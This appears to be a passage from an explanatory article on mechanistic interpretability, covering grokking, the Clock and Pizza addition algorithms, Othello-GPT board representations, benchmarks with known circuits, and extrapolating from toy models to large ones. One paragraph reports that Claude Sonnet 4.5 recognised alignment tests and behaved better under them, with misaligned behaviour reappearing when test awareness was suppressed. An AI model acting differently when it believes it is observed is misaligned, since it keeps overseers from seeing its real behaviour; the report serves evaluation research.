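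In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The network was replacing memorisation with the algorithm, but the memorised components still disturbed its answers for unseen pairs. The test loss dropped suddenly only when weight decay removed most of these components, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, so test accuracy alone would not have shown the thousands of epochs of steady progress before the drop.

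Further training runs fit this explanation. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never grokked. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues speculate that memorising takes more weight with every additional pair, while the algorithm takes the same amount however many pairs there are, so with enough data the algorithm needs less weight from the start.

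The two measures have limits as a warning system. Researchers have to know the key frequencies to use them, which normally means waiting until training is over. The paper also describes a version that checks all 56 frequencies and takes the largest effect. Neither version predicts when the jump will come, and both apply only to this task. If a large model suddenly gained an ability, researchers would need a separate measure for it, based on a mechanism they may not have worked out yet.

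### Multiplication and the choice of coordinates

The Fourier transform was a natural tool because the task was addition on a circle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), in which Chughtai and colleagues extended the analysis to other group operations, points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. An orderly mechanism can look disordered when researchers analyze it with the wrong tool.

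This seems to have happened with modular multiplication. Earlier studies found that networks trained on it used nearly all the frequencies, which suggested an algorithm much harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those studies used the wrong kind of Fourier transform. If the modulus is prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, one can write them as 3² and 3⁴ and add the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. These exponents are called discrete logarithms, and they turn multiplication into addition.

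The embedding of the paper's one-layer transformer, trained to multiply modulo 113, again contained only a few frequencies when analysed in terms of these exponents, and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network apparently used the rotation algorithm on the exponents. Everyone who studied this task knew the right answer for every input, but they also had to find the coordinates in which the network's solution looked simple.

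### The Clock and the Pizza

Even in suitable coordinates, the task doesn't determine the algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. They compared a one-layer transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention they had fixed so that it didn't depend on the input. Both learned to add perfectly, and both placed the numbers on circles. The first used the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. The second could not use attention to multiply, and learned a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

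In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The coordinates in brackets give a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference, and determines how far the midpoint lies from the centre of the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. The network has to identify that line, as if the circle were a pizza cut into thin slices.

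Two obstacles remain. The angle is half of what the network needs, and the factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. If the midpoint has the coordinates x and y, then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b))

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the corresponding sine. An MLP that sets negative values to zero can easily compute an absolute value, by adding what it gets for x to what it gets for −x. The trained networks combined more terms than this, but they worked on the same principle. Their final scores for an answer c differ from those of the Clock by one factor:

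Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is a weakness because when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and every answer scores zero. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the same midpoint even though their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three.

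The factor also provides a way to tell the algorithms apart. For the correct answer, the Clock's score should be the same whatever the difference between a and b, while the Pizza's should depend on it. Zhong and colleagues took the scores of the correct answers and calculated

distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same difference / spread among all pairs

where the spread is the standard deviation. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs explains most of the variation. The network with fixed attention had a value of 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention 0.85.

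A second test measured how a small change to either embedding affects the output. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing one has the same effect as changing the other. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one depends on the position of the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99.37% in the network with fixed attention and 33.36% in the other.

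These tests are more informative than checking whether a formula fits. After single circles were isolated in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. Someone who had heard only of the Clock might have accepted 75% as reasonable support for it.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between fixed and ordinary. The Pizza appeared with weaker attention and the Clock with stronger attention, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they learned the Clock. Some networks, especially those with more layers, used neither algorithm and arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The researchers left most of these unexplained. Nanda and colleagues had varied the depth, modulus and amount of data, but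 not the attention mechanism, and had found variants of the Clock in every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised.

A network can also compute a function perfectly without representing the concepts a mathematician would use to describe it. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) looked for several such concepts in small networks trained on group operations. They found some signs that the networks had learned that a + b equals b + a. During training, for instance, predictions for the two orders came to agree sooner than predictions for other pairs with the same sum. Probes could also detect whether both inputs belonged to certain subgroups (smaller groups contained in the larger one).

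Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that the networks treated 0, or its equivalent in other groups, as special. Accuracy on sums with 0 followed overall accuracy. When they left a number out of the training data, no network reliably predicted that adding 0 leaves it unchanged. This test may be too strict, because a network that has never received a number as input cannot have learned an embedding for it. The researchers leave open whether the networks lacked the concept of an identity element or their own methods missed it.

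### A board that the model never sees

In modular addition, the researcher knows the correct output. Some tasks also have a hidden state, which determines the correct outputs but never appears in the data. The researcher can calculate this state and check whether the network also calculates it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*.

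In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs on the board. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, from scratch on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of moves such as "C5", with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and had to predict the next move. Its training data did not describe the board or the rules.

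The trained model's most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained a second model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The second model's error rate was 0.02%, so it could not simply have been repeating sequences.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the colour of every square from the activations. Linear probes, which only form weighted sums, were wrong on more than 20% of the squares. Nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. The same probes had error rates of about 25% or more on an untrained model, so the probes alone could not account for the low error on the trained one.

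To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's most probable moves. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and wrongly added moves. Without the change to the activations, they had an average of 2.68 errors against the same altered board. The method also worked for boards that cannot occur in a real game, with an average of 0.06 errors. The model had evidently learned to keep track of the board and use that information to choose moves.

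Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this result depends on the labels. They probed the same trained model, but classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, instead of as black, white or empty. With these labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate.

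The first linear probes had failed because the players alternate. A disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next, although its colour stays the same. To recover the colour, a probe would have to swap the two labels every other move, which a weighted sum cannot do. The researchers had known the true board but described it in terms the model did not use, much as others had analysed multiplication with a transform suited to addition.

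The simpler description also made the model easier to control. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could change the colour of a square by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. The resulting predictions averaged 0.10 errors, about as few as with the earlier, more complicated method.

The board does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, so the model does not seem to always work out the board first. Near the end, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the model may have learned shortcuts that don't require the whole board. Yet changing the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, which suggests that the model uses both the board and shortcuts.

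These results come from a single architecture, and mostly from one trained network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports that all seven learned the board layout and that their learned features were very similar. Training on Othello therefore seems to produce a model of the board in a variety of transformers.

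### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

A network can make excellent predictions without learning the process behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million sequences, totaling 20 billion tokens, to predict the positions of planets. The underlying process is Newtonian mechanics, in which masses and positions determine the forces, and the forces determine how the velocities change.

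The transformer accurately predicted the paths of planets in sequences it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues then tested its inductive bias, meaning how it extrapolates when limited data allow several possibilities. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate based on the quantities that matter in Newton's laws, but the transformer showed only a weak tendency to do so.

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. Anyone who knows the ellipse and the planet's speed along it can predict its position without knowing about gravity. The transformer likewise did not need to represent forces if it could continue the curves another way, because the training objective rewarded only correct positions. In Othello, it is much harder to predict legal moves without representing the board, because whether a move is legal depends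 on the colours of discs that may have changed many times. Near the end of the game there is another way to do it, and the model seems to use it.

The two studies also set different standards. Li and colleagues tested whether their model represents the board and uses it for the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the law guides the model beyond that task. The second standard is more demanding, so a model could meet only the first. The orbit experiment involved one kind of training, so it does not show that transformers cannot learn Newton's laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the reason for the failure was still unclear and investigates which inductive biases lead a transformer to learn forces instead of only the shapes of orbits.

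## Testing interpretability methods where the answer is known

Nanda and colleagues worked out the addition network largely by hand. Researchers also use automated methods to search models for circuits or features, and these methods can return plausible but wrong answers. A common check is to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether the model can still perform the task. But as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024), different ways of ablating give different results. To find out which way to trust, researchers would have to test each one on a model whose true circuit they already know, and nobody knows the true circuits of large models.

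When researchers do know the mechanism, they can count a method's mistakes. Suppose that a circuit has 10 connections and a method returns 12, of which 8 are correct. The method has missed two connections and made four false finds. Its precision, the share of its finds that are correct, is 8/12 or 67%. Its recall, the share of the true connections that it found, is 8/10 or 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

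F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.73, and a perfect method would score 1.

### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Instructions that change the value at each position separately become MLP layers, and instructions that select positions and average their values become attention heads. Each variable in the program gets its own separate dimensions in the residual stream.

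One program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP layer writes a 1 at every position that contains an "x", and an attention head then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one. A circuit-finding method should therefore identify that layer and that head. Tracr supplies the models but no scoring method, so its users have to choose their own metrics, such as precision and recall.

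Compiled models are unusually easy to read. Gupta and colleagues note that most of their weights and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by freezing the compiled weights and training only a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model that counts "x" worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14.

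A second model, which sorts numbers, also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs. Their average cosine similarity to the original outputs was about 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The original model had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one apparently stored the position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the model worked, and an interpretability method that disagreed with it might have been right.

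### Training a network to follow a given circuit

Gupta and colleagues looked for models with natural weights and a known circuit. They started from a compiled model and trained a new transformer to compute the same thing in the same way:

1. Assign each head and MLP layer of the compiled model to a part of the new one. Leave some of the new model's heads without a counterpart.
2. Run both models on one input, but overwrite a matching part in each with its activations from a second input. Train the new model to give the same output as the compiled one.
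3. Overwrite a part of the new model that has no counterpart, and train the model to give the correct output anyway.
4. Train the model on ordinary inputs as well, so that it also gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

Earlier researchers had trained models this way without the third step. Gupta and colleagues found that parts outside the circuit still affected the output of such models, even though the models answered correctly and the parts inside the circuit behaved as intended. They included the third step and trained their main models until these models passed every intervention test on held-out data, which usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

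InterpBench contains 86 such models, all but one of which come from compiled programs. The other implements a simplified version of a circuit researchers had described in GPT-2 for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the right name.

The researchers tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. ACDC removes connections and keeps those that matter for the output, while subnetwork probing learns which parts of the network it can switch off. ACDC did significantly better (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits people had found by hand, had not established which of the two was better. A third method, edge attribution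 patching, estimates the importance of connections from gradients. It did poorly in its basic form, but a variant that combines gradients from several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

Part of this ranking may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the models. The gradients were very small, possibly because the models were trained until they passed every test. This would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage that they might not have in an ordinary model. The known circuits may also not be entirely correct. When the researchers set activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from another input, some parts outside the circuit affected the output. They mention that this may be a sign of incorrect circuits, although many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable. Each model also performs only one small task, whereas a language model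 performs many at once.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined a model of this kind with four pretrained ones, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. For the pretrained models, they measured how much of the model's behaviour a proposed circuit C reproduces:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the whole network, ∅ is the network with every component ablated, and m is the difference between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the answer that would be correct for an altered prompt. They calculated f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, so a method could not score best through a lucky choice of size. One of their two summary scores is the area under the resulting curve, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between the curve and f = 1, which is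 lower for circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes.

A good score shows that the circuit behaves like the model, but another circuit might do so equally well. Mueller and colleagues also note that the best possible score for a realistic network is hard to predict. The fifth model is useful here because they trained it to implement a known circuit for indirect object identification, which let them score methods on finding the right connections. Across the benchmark, methods that estimate importance from gradients and methods that learn which parts to switch off did best at finding circuits.

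A second part of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular intermediate quantity. Distributed alignment search performed best. It is supervised, meaning that researchers specify the quantity it should look for. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons.

### Board positions as an answer key for features

InterpBench is unsuitable for testing sparse autoencoders because its models have too few features. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) instead used Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture that was trained from scratch on 16 million human games. Probes can read the board from both models' activations, so the researchers knew many properties that a good autoencoder should find, such as a knight on f3. Counting each combination of piece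 and square gave them 768 properties for chess (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and 128 for Othello.

They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage measures whether single features match single properties. For each property, they found the feature that detects it with the highest F1 score, and then averaged these scores over the catalogue. Board reconstruction measures whether the features together reveal the position. They first identified features that had at least 95% precision for some property across 1,000 games. Whenever such a feature was active in a new game, they predicted that the property was present, and compared the predicted board with the real one. The best results were:

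| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that the information was available, so the autoencoders missed some of it. The low coverage scores are harder to interpret. A feature that responds to a common arrangement of several pieces would match any single piece poorly, but it can still help reconstruct the board. This probably explains some of the difference between the two scores.

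The answer key also revealed differences that the usual measures missed. Researchers normally judge an autoencoder by how few features it needs and how well the model works when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features scored equally well on both measures, but the larger ones had better board scores.

The main weakness is that the researchers chose the list of board properties themselves. They know the state of the board for certain, but not which of its properties the model uses as units, so an autoencoder could score lower for finding a real feature that is not on the list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a comparable measure for language is still difficult to develop.

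### Synthetic activations

To know every feature, researchers can do without a model and generate the activations themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, start from a list of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and produce each activation vector as

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength, and b is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time, and the rest have strength zero. Earlier synthetic tests often had fewer than ten independent features. In this test, some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many can only be active when a broader feature is, just as a golden retriever is always a dog.

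Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder on these vectors. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the input from only the first part of their dictionary, were best at recovering the true features but poor at reconstruction. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their features one after another, showed the opposite pattern, improving their reconstructions by exploiting the noise from overlapping directions without learning the true features. None of the five recovered the features perfectly.

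*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a more extreme case of the same problem. Its synthetic data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and the autoencoders had as many dictionary entries as there were features. Three kinds of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth kind, TopK, recovered them almost perfectly in one version of the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

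Researchers can also use synthetic activations to test the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes 35 ordinary autoencoders trained on data from SynthSAEBench, three deliberately damaged ones, and an artificial one that returns the exact values of the first 4,096 features. A reliable benchmark should give the damaged autoencoders low scores and the artificial one a high score.

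All these tests assume that activations are sums of feature directions, the structure autoencoders are designed to find. Real models may also contain other structures, such as features arranged in a circle. And because the synthetic vectors don't come from a network, the tests cannot show whether a method finds features that a model uses in its computations.

### A control with nothing learned to find

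In a simpler case, researchers know that the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For one version, they drew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each trained matrix. For another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. A third used the weights from before training began. For comparison, they gave the trained model random noise in place of token embeddings, with new noise each time a token occurred.

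They scored the features with automated interpretability, a common way to evaluate autoencoders on language models. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of what the feature responds to. It then receives passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks show where the feature is active. If its judgments are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

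In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. A high score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The random networks still received real text, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights may preserve or even amplify its structure. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to explain, whether or not the network has been trained.

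Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The researchers conclude that the average scores do not reflect this difference, not that autoencoders fail on trained models.

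The board-game scores, by contrast, separated trained and random models clearly. One possible reason is that they are based on specific properties of the board, which the list of moves does not state. Heap and colleagues also point to how different the data are. Meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare, so a method that looks for rarely active features may find them even in a random network, but useful concepts in chess need not be rare.

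### Which connections are real?

Researchers sometimes disagree about what the correct answer is. When features are in superposition, the connections between them overlap too, so some of the weights that appear to connect two features are side effects of the overlap. These are called interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) compares ways to define them.

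They used a toy model of superposition that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to restore them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrix WᵀW has an entry for every pair of features, giving how strongly one affects the other. Since the task is only to copy each feature, an ideal network would connect each feature only to itself. The trained network also has many connections between different features, called interference weights. When the researchers trained a second network with a different seed, the real weights, which connect each feature to itself, were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

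One definition of interference is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal one. Another counts a weight as real, rather than as interference, if removing it increases the network's loss. These definitions can give different results when superposition has made a useful weight smaller than it should be. The first counts the shortfall as interference, while the second counts the weight as real.

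Neither definition is practical for every weight in a large model, since ten million features would give 10¹⁴ pairs to test. Olah and colleagues examined four substitutes that need less computation, including the size of a weight and how often it has an effect. They compared these with the second definition, counting a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The substitutes looked much more promising when the researchers measured how much of the reduction in loss they captured, rather than how many real weights they found. In a more complicated toy model, which compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them.

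The experiment can show that two definitions differ and how closely an easy-to-compute measure matches one of them, but not which definition is right, because the researchers had to choose one to treat as correct. They describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

### Casper's challenges

The researchers who build these tests usually know the answers. In February 2023, however, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, set two puzzles for others to solve and kept the answers secret. He trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and a small transformer on pairs of numbers, labeling the data in each case by a secret rule. Contestants had to work out each rule from the trained network and explain how the network computed it. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles within a few months. The image classifier compared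 each picture with a 1 and with a 1 whose light and dark were reversed.

Casper accepted the solutions but said that both problems were entirely toy problems and that future challenges should not be. In his view, toy problems, hand-picked tasks and methods that do not scale have helped make mechanistic interpretability relatively unproductive. A commenter replied that researchers should keep using toy problems alongside others, because they take few resources, let more people contribute, and isolate one difficulty at a time. The commenter added that researchers can use them to improve a new method before committing many resources to it, and can discard whatever later fails to scale.

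The two positions are partly compatible. The commenter also did not want only toy problems, and Casper's puzzles showed that people could recover an unknown rule from a network. But the solvers knew there was one rule to find and that it was probably simple, which someone studying a large model cannot assume. Auditing games, in which teams search larger language models for a hidden property, come closer to that situation.

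### Does failure count for more than success?

People who build easy tests often defend them by saying that failing one proves much more than passing it. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in their small models will not give faithful results in the most advanced ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same argument about autoencoders that fail on data designed to suit them. Lindner and colleagues call such evaluations "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

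Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method has a 50% chance of working on large models. If it does work on them, it has a 95% chance of passing the easy test, and if it doesn't, it has a 60% chance. By Bayes' rule, passing raises the 50% to only 61%, but failing lowers it to 11%. If the easy test lacks something the method relies on, even a method that works on large models might have only a 70% chance of passing, and failing would then lower the 50% only to 43%. The asymmetry therefore depends on the easy case really being easier for that method.

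A small model could be the harder case for several reasons. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might depend on features of real models that compiled ones lack. The tiny gradients in InterpBench are a likely example. Active features also interfered with each other much more in the data for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which had about 20 of them in 100 dimensions, than in SynthSAEBench, which had about 34 in 768. Some researchers believe that larger models have clearer neurons. If they are right, a method that looks for one meaning per neuron could fail on a small model and work on a large one.

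When a method fails a test, researchers should find out why before giving up on it. This is easier when the answer is known, because researchers can change one property of the test at a time. With SynthSAEBench, for instance, they can remove the hierarchy among features and see whether an autoencoder recovers more of them. If it still fails on sparse, independent features with little overlap, the problem is probably the autoencoder rather than the test.

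There is some direct evidence that testing a method only on small models can give researchers too much confidence in it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia model, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew.

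A method's success on a toy model means more when results on the toy match results on large models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns in their synthetic data that researchers had already seen in autoencoders trained on language models, such as the good features and poor reconstructions of the Matryoshka design. They knew of these patterns beforehand, so it would be stronger evidence if the benchmark predicted a new one. Their explanation of how Matching Pursuit autoencoders exploit noise could provide such a test, if someone finds a way to check it in a language model.

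## When a finding in a small model holds in a large one

Researchers who work out how a small network does something usually hope to learn about larger ones, and sometimes they do. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer transformers, and other researchers have since found them in models with billions of parameters. Other findings have held only partly in larger models. Whether a finding holds in a larger model depends on how the two models differ and whether those differences affect the mechanism.

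### What separates a toy from a frontier model

Small and large models differ most obviously in capacity. A network with few dimensions and few neurons cannot represent everything useful in its data, so it leaves some things out or learns only rough solutions. Its mechanism may be a workaround that a larger model doesn't need. A larger model may also use mechanisms that require more heads or layers than the small one has.

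Small and large models also differ in their training data. Nanda and colleagues studied an addition network trained only on sums, so all of its weights were available for addition. In a language model, arithmetic has to share the weights with every other subject, and numbers also appear in dates, prices and addresses.

Some toy models lack parts of the standard architecture. Attention-only transformers, for example, have no MLP layers. Even when all the usual parts are present, architecture can change how much a mechanism matters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a conventional transformer with "grown" models, which gain layers during training, and "looped" models, which run some layers more than once. When the researchers ablated a large share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more of their ability to use context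 than the conventional one.

Researchers usually only pretrain toy models, while companies train frontier models further, for example with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely. This further training could build new mechanisms, or only change when the model uses the ones it has. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a project in which two researchers compared a reasoning model, which works through problems at length, with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. Once a sentence had begun with "Wait", the base model could continue it fairly well. The researchers then had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only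 to determine when to go back, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. At least in this case, later training seems to have taught the model when to use an ability it already had, so findings about the base model would remain relevant.

Finally, a small model may not have the behaviour researchers want to study. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. A two-layer transformer cannot recognise tests, so nobody could have studied this in one.

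### An argument with four premises

The inference from a small model to a large one can be written out as follows:

1. The small model uses mechanism M.
2. M arises from conditions C, such as a property of the data, and not from the model's small size.
3. The large model meets conditions C.
4. The large model has no better solution, and nothing in it masks M.

If all four are true, the large model should use M as well. Each premise needs its own evidence.

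To show that the small model uses a proposed mechanism, researchers have to intervene on the network, and preferably repeat the test on networks trained from different seeds. A formula that fits the activations is not enough, since the Clock formula also fitted the Pizza network fairly well.

To show that M comes from C, researchers can train models of several sizes under the same conditions and see whether M persists. They can then keep the size fixed and change C to see whether M disappears. Rohweder and colleagues ran the second experiment by removing the hierarchy from their synthetic data. Both experiments require training models from scratch.

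Researchers can partly check whether the large model meets C when its training data is published, as it is for Pythia and OLMo. With a closed model such as Claude or GPT-4, outsiders have to guess.

The last premise is the hardest to support, because no experiment on the small model can show what else a large one has learned. Researchers have to ablate M in the large model and compare the damage with that from ablating random parts. Even then, little damage could mean that M is unimportant or that other parts have compensated for its loss, as in the Hydra effect.

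The argument therefore cannot replace work on the large model, but it gives researchers something specific to look for. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The total chance that the large model uses M is higher, because it could also use M for some other reason, but researchers cannot determine that total from the toy model.

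### Specimens and representations

Biologists have long extended findings from one species to others. In *What's So Special about Model Organisms?* (2011), the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli distinguish between the representational target and the representational scope of a laboratory species such as the fruit fly. The target is the phenomenon under study, for example inheritance, and the scope is the range of organisms to which researchers hope to extend the results. One species can have a wide scope for one target and a narrow scope for another. Similarly, a two-layer transformer may be a good guide to how attention heads in different layers combine in larger models, but a poor guide to how those models store facts.

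A small trained transformer is an example of the kind of system researchers want to understand, just as a fruit fly is an example of an animal. It has the same parts as a large transformer and is trained with the same algorithm. Fruit flies share mechanisms with other animals because they have common ancestors, but separately trained networks have no common ancestor. If they share a mechanism, the cause must be something in their architecture, data or training, which is why the argument needs the premise about conditions.

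Other toy models only represent their target. Physicists can learn about a planet's orbit from a model in which the planet is a point and no other planets exist. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2018), in *Understanding (with) Toy Models*, distinguish toy models embedded in a well-confirmed theory from autonomous ones, which are not. An embedded model can show how something actually happens, if certain conditions hold, while an autonomous one may only show how it could happen. The planet model is embedded, because physicists can use Newton's theory to calculate how much the omissions matter. Deep learning has no comparably well-confirmed theory, so an equation that represents a language model is usually autonomous.

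The same network can be a specimen for one purpose and a representation for another. The modular addition network is a specimen of a trained transformer, but someone who uses it to explain how Claude adds 36 and 59 is treating it as a representation of a different task. They need a further argument that the differences between the tasks don't matter.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known mechanism that researchers found in a toy and then looked for in large models. Suppose that a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has just reached "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. Two attention heads in different layers then work together to continue the pattern:

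1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head looks from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there. The vector at "Dursley" now includes the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" searches for positions that follow a "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the current position and raises its score as the next token.

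The later head relies on the output of the earlier one, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random tokens that never appeared together in training.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism of induction heads from the weights of a two-layer attention-only transformer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied 34 transformers, including models with one to six layers that they trained for the purpose and a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

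In every model with more than one layer, this measure rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction loss) to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. Neither happened in one-layer models. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the token before each position without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than usual. This is evidence for the premise about conditions, since the ability appeared when the architecture made induction heads possible.

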